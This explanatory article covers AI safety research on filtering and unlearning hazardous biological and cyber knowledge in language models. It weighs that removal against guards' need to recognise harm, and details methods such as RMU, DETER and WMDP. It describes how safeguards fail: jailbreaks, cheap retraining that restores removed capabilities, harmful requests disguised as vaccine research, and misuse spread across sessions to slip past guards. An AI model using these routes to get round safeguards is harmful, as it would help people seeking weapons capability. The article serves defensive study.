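# Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AI Models While Keeping the Ability to Detect Harm

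## Why removing dangerous knowledge can conflict with detecting it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text. Some of that text contains hazardous knowledge, which is information that would materially help someone do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. To keep this knowledge from people who would misuse it, developers can either try to make a model that does not have it or leave it in the model and put protections around it.

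A safeguard has to recognise a dangerous request before it can stop it, and recognising one seems to require some of the knowledge that removal takes out. The conflict is worst where knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, as is common in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

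### How a model comes to know things

A language model gets most of its knowledge in one stage of training and most of its behaviour in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes both stages. In the first, called pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and when it is wrong, the training procedure adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. Developers don't choose which individual facts the model keeps. A model that learns to predict virology papers well also learns some virology. Pretraining takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving.

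Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Developers train the model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), or reward the answers they want and penalise the others (reinforcement learning), so that it learns to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Fine-tuning can also teach facts, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes post-training as mostly drawing out capabilities the model gained in pretraining, so a model that declines to answer a question may well still have the knowledge to answer it.

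The case for removing dangerous knowledge also depends on how the developer releases the model. Under API-only release, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over a connection called an application programming interface (API), so the developer can screen each request, keep records and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and retrain the weights. The developer cannot recall the model, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag between advanced open-weight models and the best proprietary ones at only several months. The case for removing knowledge is strongest for open-weight models because a screening system on a company's server cannot check requests to a copy on someone else's computer.

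### Taking knowledge out, or guarding it

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) sorts safeguards by when they act. A developer can prevent a capability from forming during pretraining, remove it afterwards, or leave it in place and restrict access to it.

Data filtering is the main way to prevent a model from learning hazardous knowledge. In the basic procedure, which Anthropic described in August 2025, a classifier scores every document in the training data for harmfulness, the developer discards documents above some threshold, and the model trains from scratch on the rest. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead, so that one hazardous passage does not remove a whole useful document from the training data.

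Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the material. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as a model that no longer shows the knowledge or behaviour found in a chosen set of examples but does everything unrelated as well as before. One method, gradient ascent, runs the usual training step in reverse on those examples, making the model worse at predicting them. Another, representation misdirection, pushes the model's internal activity towards random noise whenever it processes text on the unwanted subject.

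With either approach, the developer has to choose a forget domain, the subject the model should not know, and a retain domain, the subjects it should still know. In experiments, the forget domain is often a harmless stand-in. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because their models were too small to show any really dangerous capability. Researchers also use proxy knowledge, which is related to hazardous knowledge but less dangerous.

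Four common protections leave the knowledge where it is:

- Refusal training is post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.
- A guard model, or safety classifier, is a model that reads requests or answers and judges whether they are harmful. On Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models of 2026, a request that sets off the biology classifier goes to a less capable model, Opus 5, instead.
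- Human red-teamers play the attacker and try to draw harmful answers out of a model, so that the developer can fix the weakness.
- Monitoring of use looks for misuse in the record of what users have done. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes investigators who traced harmful activity, banned the accounts and used the findings to strengthen other safeguards. Some of the users had spread their work over many sessions so that no single one gave away its purpose, something a guard reading one request at a time could easily miss.

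All of these safeguards can fail while the model still has the knowledge. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's protections, have defeated both refusal training and guard models. A guard model also protects only while it is switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company's bioweapon classifiers had been off for those chats over eleven months. A model that never had the knowledge would not have depended on the classifiers.

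### Three questions about a disease

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how an infectious disease spreads, how researchers test a vaccine against it, and how someone could make it worse. A guard should allow the first two questions and block only the third. In September 2026, the American news outlet WDBO carried a report that users had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

A guard model hardly needs to know any biology to catch a bluntly harmful question. But a careful attacker would phrase the question as vaccine research, and the guard would then need to know something about what the requested work would produce. If the developer has removed that knowledge, the guard may not be able to tell the attacker's question from a real vaccine researcher's.

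Removing hazardous knowledge also tends to remove harmless knowledge. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), standard unlearning methods damage harmless science because hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary and lines of reasoning. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found such damage in both neighboring and unrelated subjects, where the standard tests had missed it. The vaccine question falls in an area where this damage is likely.

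Barez and colleagues argue that removing dual-use knowledge can leave blind spots in a model's own safety mechanisms. For example, a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may fail to spot or avoid similar ones in a new setting. They report no experiment of their own to show how large these blind spots are. Rathi and Radford found evidence against the simplest version of this worry. Their models, trained without medical text, responded better to refusal training on medicine than an unfiltered model did. But that test removed a whole subject, and separating the vaccine question from the question about making the disease worse requires a distinction within one subject.

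The conflict also depends on which model loses the knowledge. It is strongest when the same model has to answer users and recognise what it should refuse, or when the developer builds the guard from the same filtered base model. A separate guard could in principle keep the knowledge removed from the public model, but the developer would then have to protect the guard too.

Barez and colleagues see further limits to unlearning dual-use knowledge. A fact may be stored in a fairly definite place in a model, but a capability depends on many facts and skills working together, so a model may rebuild a harmful capability from harmless parts. In the example, a model that had unlearned every text about making the disease worse could still work towards an answer from what it knows about spread and vaccines. Removing that knowledge too would mean losing the two harmless answers.

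The other difficulty is that whether knowledge is dangerous depends on context. Security professionals routinely use details of software flaws that other people could use to cause harm, and deleting those details from a model removes them for everyone. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be part of a safety framework but not all of it. They think it is better suited to privacy, where the task is to remove specific, identifiable data.

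Keeping all the knowledge does not settle every case either. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reported for The New York Times that Anthropic had shut down research by scientists using its models without being able to tell whether the work was legitimate. Research that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a pathogen. Anthropic lacked information about the scientists and their purposes, which the guard could not have supplied even with more knowledge of biology.

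### How to score a guard

Claims about guards are based on a few simple measures. For example, a guard might receive 300 questions, 100 of each kind, and block 90 of the questions about making the disease worse and 10 of the questions about vaccines.

The detection rate is the share of harmful questions that the guard stops, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Researchers also call it recall. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless questions that it stops by mistake: 10 out of 200, or 5%. Precision is the share of stopped questions that really were harmful. The guard stopped 100 in all and 90 deserved it, so precision is 90%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

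F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high. For this guard it comes to 0.90.

Suppose a guard cannot distinguish the vaccine question from the question about making the disease worse. It can allow both, which reduces its detection rate to zero, or block both, which denies every vaccine researcher an answer. The table shows the second choice and two other cases.

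| Case | Detection rate (recall) | False alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard that mostly tells the questions apart | 90% | 5% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Guard that stops both the vaccine question and the harmful one | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Guard that stops every question about the disease | 100% | 100% | 33% | 0.50 |
| First guard again, with 10 harmful questions among 10,000 harmless ones | 90% | 5% | about 2% | 0.03 |

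In the last row, the guard is the same but harmful questions are rare, as one would expect on a public service. It catches 9 of the 10 harmful questions but raises 500 false alarms, so nearly all the questions it stops are harmless. A published precision or F1 score from a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to how often a guard's alarms will be correct in use.

Fable 5 began close to the third row. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false alarms because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model. Fewer fallbacks alone don't show that the detection rate was maintained, but Anthropic also reported that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content. Virology requests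 still go to Opus 5, so a professional working on vaccines would still trigger the classifier often.

Recall and precision also matter for the classifier that filters training data, since low recall leaves hazardous text in the training set and low precision removes good science. Rathi and Radford normally set their threshold where F1 was highest. They also found that lowering the threshold, which raises recall but reduces precision, could make even a poor classifier effective if the developer uses enough computing power for pretraining.

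### What "defensive" knowledge is for

People who want to keep hazardous knowledge for defensive purposes may have quite different needs in mind.

Recognising harm is the narrowest of these abilities. A guard model only has to decide whether to block the question about making the disease worse, not answer it, so it may need much less knowledge than a full answer would require.

To test whether a model could give a useful answer to a dangerous question, someone has to ask the question and judge the answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Developers can make that kind of judgement only by testing. The Singapore Consensus points out that testers of open-weight models must also measure what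 a model could do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm.

Helping legitimate defenders requires the most knowledge, because they need the answer itself. A vaccine researcher may have to know how a pathogen changes. Security researchers write proof-of-concept exploits, which are small working attacks that show a flaw is real. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a scheme in which a developer would block requests for these exploits from all but authorised users. A model without the knowledge can't help these people, however well it recognises harm. Evidence that a guard can recognise harm with little knowledge would therefore ease the conflict over recognition, but it wouldn't make the model more useful to defenders.

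### Three ways to respond

One response is to remove the knowledge everywhere. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, argues that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be much help if it lacks the dangerous knowledge.

Another approach is to keep the knowledge and train the model's behaviour, as Jeff Wu argued in *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021). Safety then depends on whether the trained behaviour, and any safeguards around it, hold up against people trying to break them.

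The remaining response is to divide the knowledge between models and users, for instance by giving the public a filtered model and vetted laboratories a fuller one. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users, since the same question can be harmless from one person and harmful from another. Training a separate model for each group is expensive. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes early research on a cheaper alternative, in which a single model stores each dual-use subject in a compartment that the developer can delete. Even with this approach, some dual-use capabilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

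## What filtering and unlearning take out of a model

A model can score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge either because it never learned the facts or because something stops it from using facts it still has. The scores may look the same, but in the second case someone can recover the knowledge far more easily. The difference also affects what a guard built from the same model could do.

### How RMU works

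*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which researchers still use as a standard comparison for newer methods. It also introduced WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25% on the test.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. Most training methods adjust a model according to its final output, but RMU adjusts it according to the vectors at one chosen layer. RMU trains the model so that these vectors move towards a single random point when it reads forget text (for biology, research papers on the subjects in the test) and stay close to their original values when it reads retain text.

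Training does this by minimising a loss, which is a number that measures how far the model is from the desired result. RMU's loss has two parts:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average over forget tokens of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain tokens of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

- t is a token of text.
- M(t) is the vector that the model now produces for that token at the chosen layer.
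- M₀(t) is the vector that a frozen copy of the original model produces for it.
- u is a random vector of length 1, which stays the same throughout training.
- c sets how far along that direction the target point lies.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two vectors: subtract them number by number, square the differences and add them up.
- α sets how much the retain text counts compared with the forget text.

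Suppose each vector had only two numbers and the target point c·u were (6, 8). A forget token at (1, 2) would add 5² + 6² = 61 to the forget loss, so training would push it towards (6, 8), along with every other forget token. If a retain token moved from (2, 1) in the original model to (2, 2) in the new one, it would add only 1 to the retain loss. But with a large α, even such small movements raise the total loss a lot, so the retain vectors hardly move.

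Li and colleagues changed the weights in only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. Their experiments suggested that later layers have difficulty processing the unusually large vectors that result. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives another reason why the method works. Its example is a model that should forget that a father was a florist and a mother was a game developer. If RMU moves both parents' vectors to the same point, later layers receive identical input for both, and the model has to give the same answer when asked about either parent's job.

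That could be a problem for a guard, because if the vaccine question and the question about making the disease worse both ended up at the target point, later layers could not separate them. In practice, the vectors may only get close to that point. Adaptive RMU, a variant described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), keeps the random direction but sets the distance for each forget text in proportion to the size of its original vectors.

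The table shows scores before and after RMU on three open-weight models of the time. MMLU is a general exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Biology proxy questions | Cyber proxy questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

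RMU did much better than earlier methods. The earlier method that removed the most biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B still left it scoring 43.8% on the biology questions, and cut its score on a test of conversation from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU cut the conversation score only to 7.10.

However, the MMLU average doesn't show the losses in subjects close to the forget domain. RMU preserved scores on college biology and college computer science but greatly lowered them on virology and computer security. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles as the retain text. They had also collected harmless biology papers, but RMU worked better when the retain text was quite different from the forget text, because similar text could teach the model the unwanted material again. So nothing in the retain text specifically protected knowledge of harmless virology, which a vaccine researcher would ask about.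 Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general capabilities.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge was still inside the model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to pick out the right answers, but the probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak that quickly got answers from the original Yi-34B produced only gibberish from the unlearned version, though they tested the jailbreak on just one question per subject. Because they had changed only three layers, they still wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

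Later research supported that doubt by showing that unlearned knowledge can often be recovered. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* summarizes the evidence on both unlearning and refusal training, reporting that jailbreaks or a few hundred steps of retraining can restore the lost capability at negligible cost. Li and colleagues had not designed RMU to withstand retraining. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply unlearning as the last step before anyone uses the model, but that does not help with open-weight models.

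### Filtering the documents instead

Filtering should leave less hazardous knowledge to recover, because the model never sees most of the material. EleutherAI tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their two-stage filter screened more than 400 million documents.

The first stage checks each document against a keyword list. The researchers had a language model extract specialised terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had labelled as containing biothreat proxy knowledge. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, passed without further review.

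The list is broad. A random sample of it includes "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", so an article about designing vaccines could easily contain two listed terms. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the proxy documents, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless.

The second stage was meant to keep some of the flagged documents in the training data. A small classifier estimates the probability that each piece of a flagged document contains proxy knowledge. If any piece scores above 0.0105, or about 1%, the filter drops the whole document. The threshold was deliberately set low, to remove too much rather than too little. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would have dropped less than 1% of the pretraining documents. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

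EleutherAI then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more examples of questions and instructions. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the researchers removed every document with two or more listed terms in both phases. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same in the first phase, but in the second they used the classifier to restore some of the flagged documents. The models were otherwise identical and trained on the same number of tokens, so differences in their scores should come from the filtering.

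| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat proxy questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat proxy questions, no options shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Guessing the last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Continuing everyday situations | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

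The first row leaves out about a third of the questions, because three other models had answered them correctly from the options alone. For the second row, the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the model could not compare them. Chance is 25% in both rows. The filtered models scored at about chance when they saw no options, but well above it on multiple choice.

There is less evidence on general biology. EleutherAI tested high-school and college biology separately and reported only minor effects on general capabilities, but its claim of no apparent net loss covers only subjects outside biology. It left virology out of both the biology test and the test of other subjects because virology overlaps so much with the proxy questions. Neither test therefore shows how much harmless virology the filter removed, and virology was the subject that RMU had damaged.

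### Three hundred million tokens of retraining

EleutherAI then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of biothreat proxy papers, from the same collection that the test questions came from. Scores rose for every model, but EleutherAI found that the filtered models were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps of retraining.

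The filtered models did learn from the retraining, and the paper notes that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could probably run thousands more. Stephen Casper, one of the paper's lead authors, made a stronger claim in a University of Oxford announcement (2025), saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

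EleutherAI expected good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and papers had cost more than $200,000 to put together, and truly hazardous material might be much harder to assemble than a proxy. The protein-model researchers estimated that the computing needed to reverse EleutherAI's filtering would cost less than $100, assuming a suitable dataset was already available. They assumed the 300 million tokens were enough to restore the lost performance, which is more pessimistic than EleutherAI's own account.

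### The open-book test

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that it is given. To measure this, EleutherAI had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but trivial with the abstract. In the closed-book version the model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract.

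The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to answer from memory, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given a technical passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but left the models able to read such a passage and find the answer in it.

EleutherAI ran the same test on models with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's processing of text on an unwanted subject. Like RMU, it preserves the vectors for harmless text and changes those for harmful text. But while RMU pushes the harmful-text vectors towards one fixed point, circuit breaking turns each one until it is at right angles to the original, to erase the information it carried. The models with circuit breaking tended to fail even when the abstract they were given contained the answer.

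This makes the two methods complementary. Filtering withstands retraining much better, and circuit breaking makes it harder to use a filtered model with a search tool. Together they also resisted some kinds of attack better than either did alone. But no combination held up when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the relevant passage.

The ability to use supplied information could be an advantage for a guard, which always has the request in front of it and can also be given reference material, so it doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training. In principle, a guard built from a filtered model could read and apply a short description of how vaccine research differs from work that would make a disease worse. The sensitive text would then be in a document that the developer controls, not in the model's weights. Circuit breaking would prevent this, since the guard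 would be least able to read the texts it most needed to judge.

The evidence for such a guard is only indirect, because EleutherAI tested whether models could find an answer stated in an abstract. A guard would have to infer the purpose of an attacker's question about vaccine research, since the question would not state it.

The same ability helps an attacker who connects a filtered model to a search engine. EleutherAI notes that the model would probably add little, because a person who can search for the passage can also read it. This argument is weaker if the person needs help understanding the passage.

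### Making removal last longer

EleutherAI tried to strengthen filtering by teaching its models false information about biothreats. It had Claude rewrite the proxy papers to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the training data. This didn't convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions, perhaps because the models became familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

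Another addition to filtering has worked better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters, with medicine as the domain to forget and biology as the nearest domain to retain. They filtered out the most medical 20% of the training text but kept the most strongly medical of those documents as examples of what the model should not learn. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one reversed step (gradient ascent) on these examples.

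To measure how long the removal lasted, Glarou and Jaggi retrained each model on medical papers and counted the training tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives their results for the largest models. The middle columns show how much less likely each model was to produce correct answers than the unfiltered model. A high number is therefore good for medicine, the subject being removed, but bad for biology, which the models were supposed to retain.

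| Method | Medicine | Biology | Retraining needed (tokens) | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering alone | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million | 2.16× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million | 1.47× |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million | 20.36× |

The RMU model seemed to have lost the most medical knowledge before retraining, but it caught up with about a fourteenth of the retraining that the DETER model needed. A test given right after removal is therefore a poor guide to how long the removal will last. Glarou and Jaggi saw the same thing when they changed how the training procedure in their own method keeps track of past adjustments. In small models, one version seemed to have removed far more medical knowledge, but nearly all of the difference disappeared within the first few steps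 of retraining. That version had also done much more damage to knowledge of biology.

Undoing DETER took about 3 times as much retraining as undoing filtering in the smallest model, and about 20 times as much in the largest. This trend is encouraging because the models people worry about are much bigger. But the 2.09 million tokens that undid DETER were only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and DETER's lead over token filtering on medical exam questions disappeared with longer retraining.

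These token counts can't be compared directly with EleutherAI's 300 million. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, while EleutherAI tested a model nearly seven times as large with exam questions on a different subject. A method tested on all of medicine also may not work as well on a narrow hazardous subject.

### Proteins instead of words

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Scientists use these models to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. Developers usually release them openly, and someone could misuse them to help design dangerous pathogens. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the researchers removed viral proteins from the training data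 and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral protein sequences but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. This effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other mutations.

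Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. But most of the relevant protein data is already public, whereas EleutherAI was counting on biothreat text being hard to obtain. The researchers suggest that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data. They measured only how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, and no benchmark yet connects such scores to the ability to cause harm.

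How much missing knowledge a model can fill in by itself seems to depend on how closely the removed data resembles what is left. When the researchers removed only some families of virus, the damage stayed mostly within those families, so the models had not made up for it by learning from other viruses. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that models trained on genomes can quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, such as by generalising between species of the same genus. Both results may be right, because a genus is a much narrower group than a family. A filter that removes one dangerous species but leaves its close relatives could then achieve very little.

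### Facts, skills and the ability to express them

Filtering mainly removes facts. It suits specialised facts because they appear in only a small part of the training data. To check that its filtered models lacked the knowledge and weren't just bad at exam-style questions, EleutherAI further trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on nearly 100,000 exam-style documents. Both improved by about 2 percentage points on the proxy questions, and the gap between them remained.

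Skills are harder to filter out, because a model can learn them from harmless text. The open-book test shows this for reading, and the protein models show it for a more technical skill. Training a filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins also improved its predictions of the effects of viral mutations. The model recovered only part of what it had lost, so the viral data had contributed something that the non-viral data did not replace. This partial recovery is some evidence for Barez and colleagues' concern that a model could rebuild a harmful capability from harmless parts.

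Unlearning and circuit breaking seem to mostly impair a model's ability to express knowledge. The clearest evidence is a test in which EleutherAI retrained its models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their scores on the proxy questions, while the filtered models did not improve. If the Wikipedia text had contained the answers, the filtered models should have improved too, so the models with circuit breaking must have had the knowledge all along.

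Filtering is also less reliable at preventing bad behaviour than at removing facts. Earlier studies found that some models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were easier to manipulate than unfiltered models, even after safety training. The researchers suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. EleutherAI suspects this applies to general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request, but not to precise scientific facts. If so, a model that lacks the facts about how to make a disease worse could still recognise an explicit request to do so, though perhaps not a disguised one.

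## The hazardous knowledge needed to build and test safeguards

Before a developer can remove hazardous text from a model's training data, someone has to decide which text is hazardous. EleutherAI started from papers that experts had already labelled. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built a filter at Anthropic for information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents to test it on, so they used a language model to write some.

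### From a constitution to a filter

Chen and colleagues worked from a constitution, a document that describes in ordinary language what counts as harmful content. Its writers need to know the subject well. In the disease example, the constitution would have to separate papers about testing a vaccine from papers about making the disease worse, even if both describe similar experiments. If the writers overlook a danger, a classifier based on the constitution may miss it too.

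They tried six kinds of classifier, and all of them needed some hazardous material or knowledge.

| Classifier | How it judges a document | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the document with the constitution | A constitution, and a model that understands it |
| Prompted, second version | The same, with a constitution about a different aspect of these weapons | A second constitution |
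| Fine-tuned | A small language model applies what it learned from labelled examples | Harmful and harmless examples |
| Canary | Two models predict the document, and the classifier compares how well they do | Harmful documents |
| Word pairs | A very cheap classifier looks at which pairs of words occur | Harmful and harmless examples |
| List of names | A program measures how densely listed names appear | A list of names that call for caution |

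For the canary method, the developer has to make a model that is unusually good at predicting dangerous text. A classifier compares this canary model's perplexity on a document with an ordinary model's, because some documents are easy for any model to predict. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a document. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. If the ordinary model has a perplexity of 20 on a document and the canary has a perplexity of 8, the canary's exposure to harmful text has helped it, so the document probably resembles that text and the classifier flags it. On a page of recipes, both models might have a perplexity of 15, and the page would stay in the training data.

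Chen and colleagues made one canary by training a model further on harmful documents. They made another by putting such documents in the prompt of a helpful-only model, a version that a developer keeps for its own use and has not trained to refuse.

Chen and colleagues also used a helpful-only model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write the harmful test documents. They asked it to answer questions from WMDP, the proxy test that Li and colleagues had used for unlearning. The ordinary version would presumably have refused many of these questions. For the harmless documents, they asked ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU.

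The prompted classifier did best on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier with 0.94. The canary classifiers scored lower than both, so specialised exposure to harmful text didn't give them an advantage. The prompted classifier was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining dataset because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to read every document, so Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned classifier instead.

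### From 33.7% to 30.8%

They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples, because the researchers drew the filtered set from a larger pool. At a medium model size, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% without filtering to 30.8% with it, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points.

Guessing gives 25%, so the filter cut the margin above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8:

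(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = one third

This is the 33% reduction that Anthropic announced. If the two scores were at opposite ends of their ranges, the true reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, one that knows a share k of the answers would score k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%, so there was little knowledge to remove. Yi-34B, by comparison, answered about three-quarters of the biology questions correctly before unlearning. The study is therefore only weak evidence of how well the same filter would work on a model that knows a lot.

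Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in harmless abilities at the filtering threshold they chose, including general knowledge, prose, code, maths, and chemistry and biology. When they filtered too aggressively, performance fell most in chemistry and biology.

Adding the list of names to the fine-tuned classifier made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents that contained those names. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the filter worse, although it had the best F1. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data.

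Chen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that real training documents differed from the synthetic ones. A model's tidy answer to an exam question doesn't look much like a forum thread or a research paper, so a classifier can do well on one kind of text and badly on the other. The second is that harm may be hard to define in a prompt, whereas a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn distinctions that nobody wrote down.

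The F1 test was also probably easy. Its harmless documents answered general chemistry and biology questions, so few of them would have closely resembled harmful ones, as a paper on vaccine research might. The study also used WMDP questions both to produce the harmful test documents and to measure what the trained models knew, so neither check would have revealed a danger that WMDP doesn't cover.

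For future work, Chen and colleagues suggest filtering training data without a classifier. A developer could use influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributes to a model's performance on a given test, and remove the documents that contribute most to harmful capabilities. But the developer would still need someone with enough hazardous knowledge to write a test of those capabilities.

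### How experts made a test they could publish

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues wanted to let other researchers measure dangerous knowledge, but a dangerous set of questions and answers would have helped attackers. Academics and technical consultants first described how someone might carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. They then wrote multiple-choice questions about what that person might need to know, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

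To stay clear of the real hazard, they asked about knowledge related to it in one of these ways:

- A precursor is earlier research that the dangerous work builds on. A model that doesn't know the precursor should also lack much of what follows from it.
- A neighbour is a topic close to the sensitive one. Li and colleagues used neighbours mainly in chemistry, where questions on the same topic can range from harmless to very dangerous.
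- A component is one part of something harmful, such as one of the several parts of a cyberweapon.

They chose mainly offensive knowledge and avoided subjects such as biosafety procedures, which a model should keep.

Experts then removed every question they thought contained sensitive information. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for such information, and outside lawyers helped review the test against United States export controls. The team later dropped some biology questions after people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI pointed out that the questions had too little dual-use potential, according to the project's notes (reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software). The team also dropped some overlong cyber questions, and the test shrank from 4,157 questions to 3,668.

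Li and colleagues tested two models, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions that experts had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Each time, the models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, which suggests that unlearning the proxy knowledge had also removed more dangerous knowledge. This is the best evidence that WMDP is a reasonable stand-in for that knowledge, but it is limited. With only 122 questions, a score can easily be off by eight percentage points by chance. The private questions were also written through the same process as the public ones, so they would share any blind spots. Outside researchers can't repeat the test without the questions.

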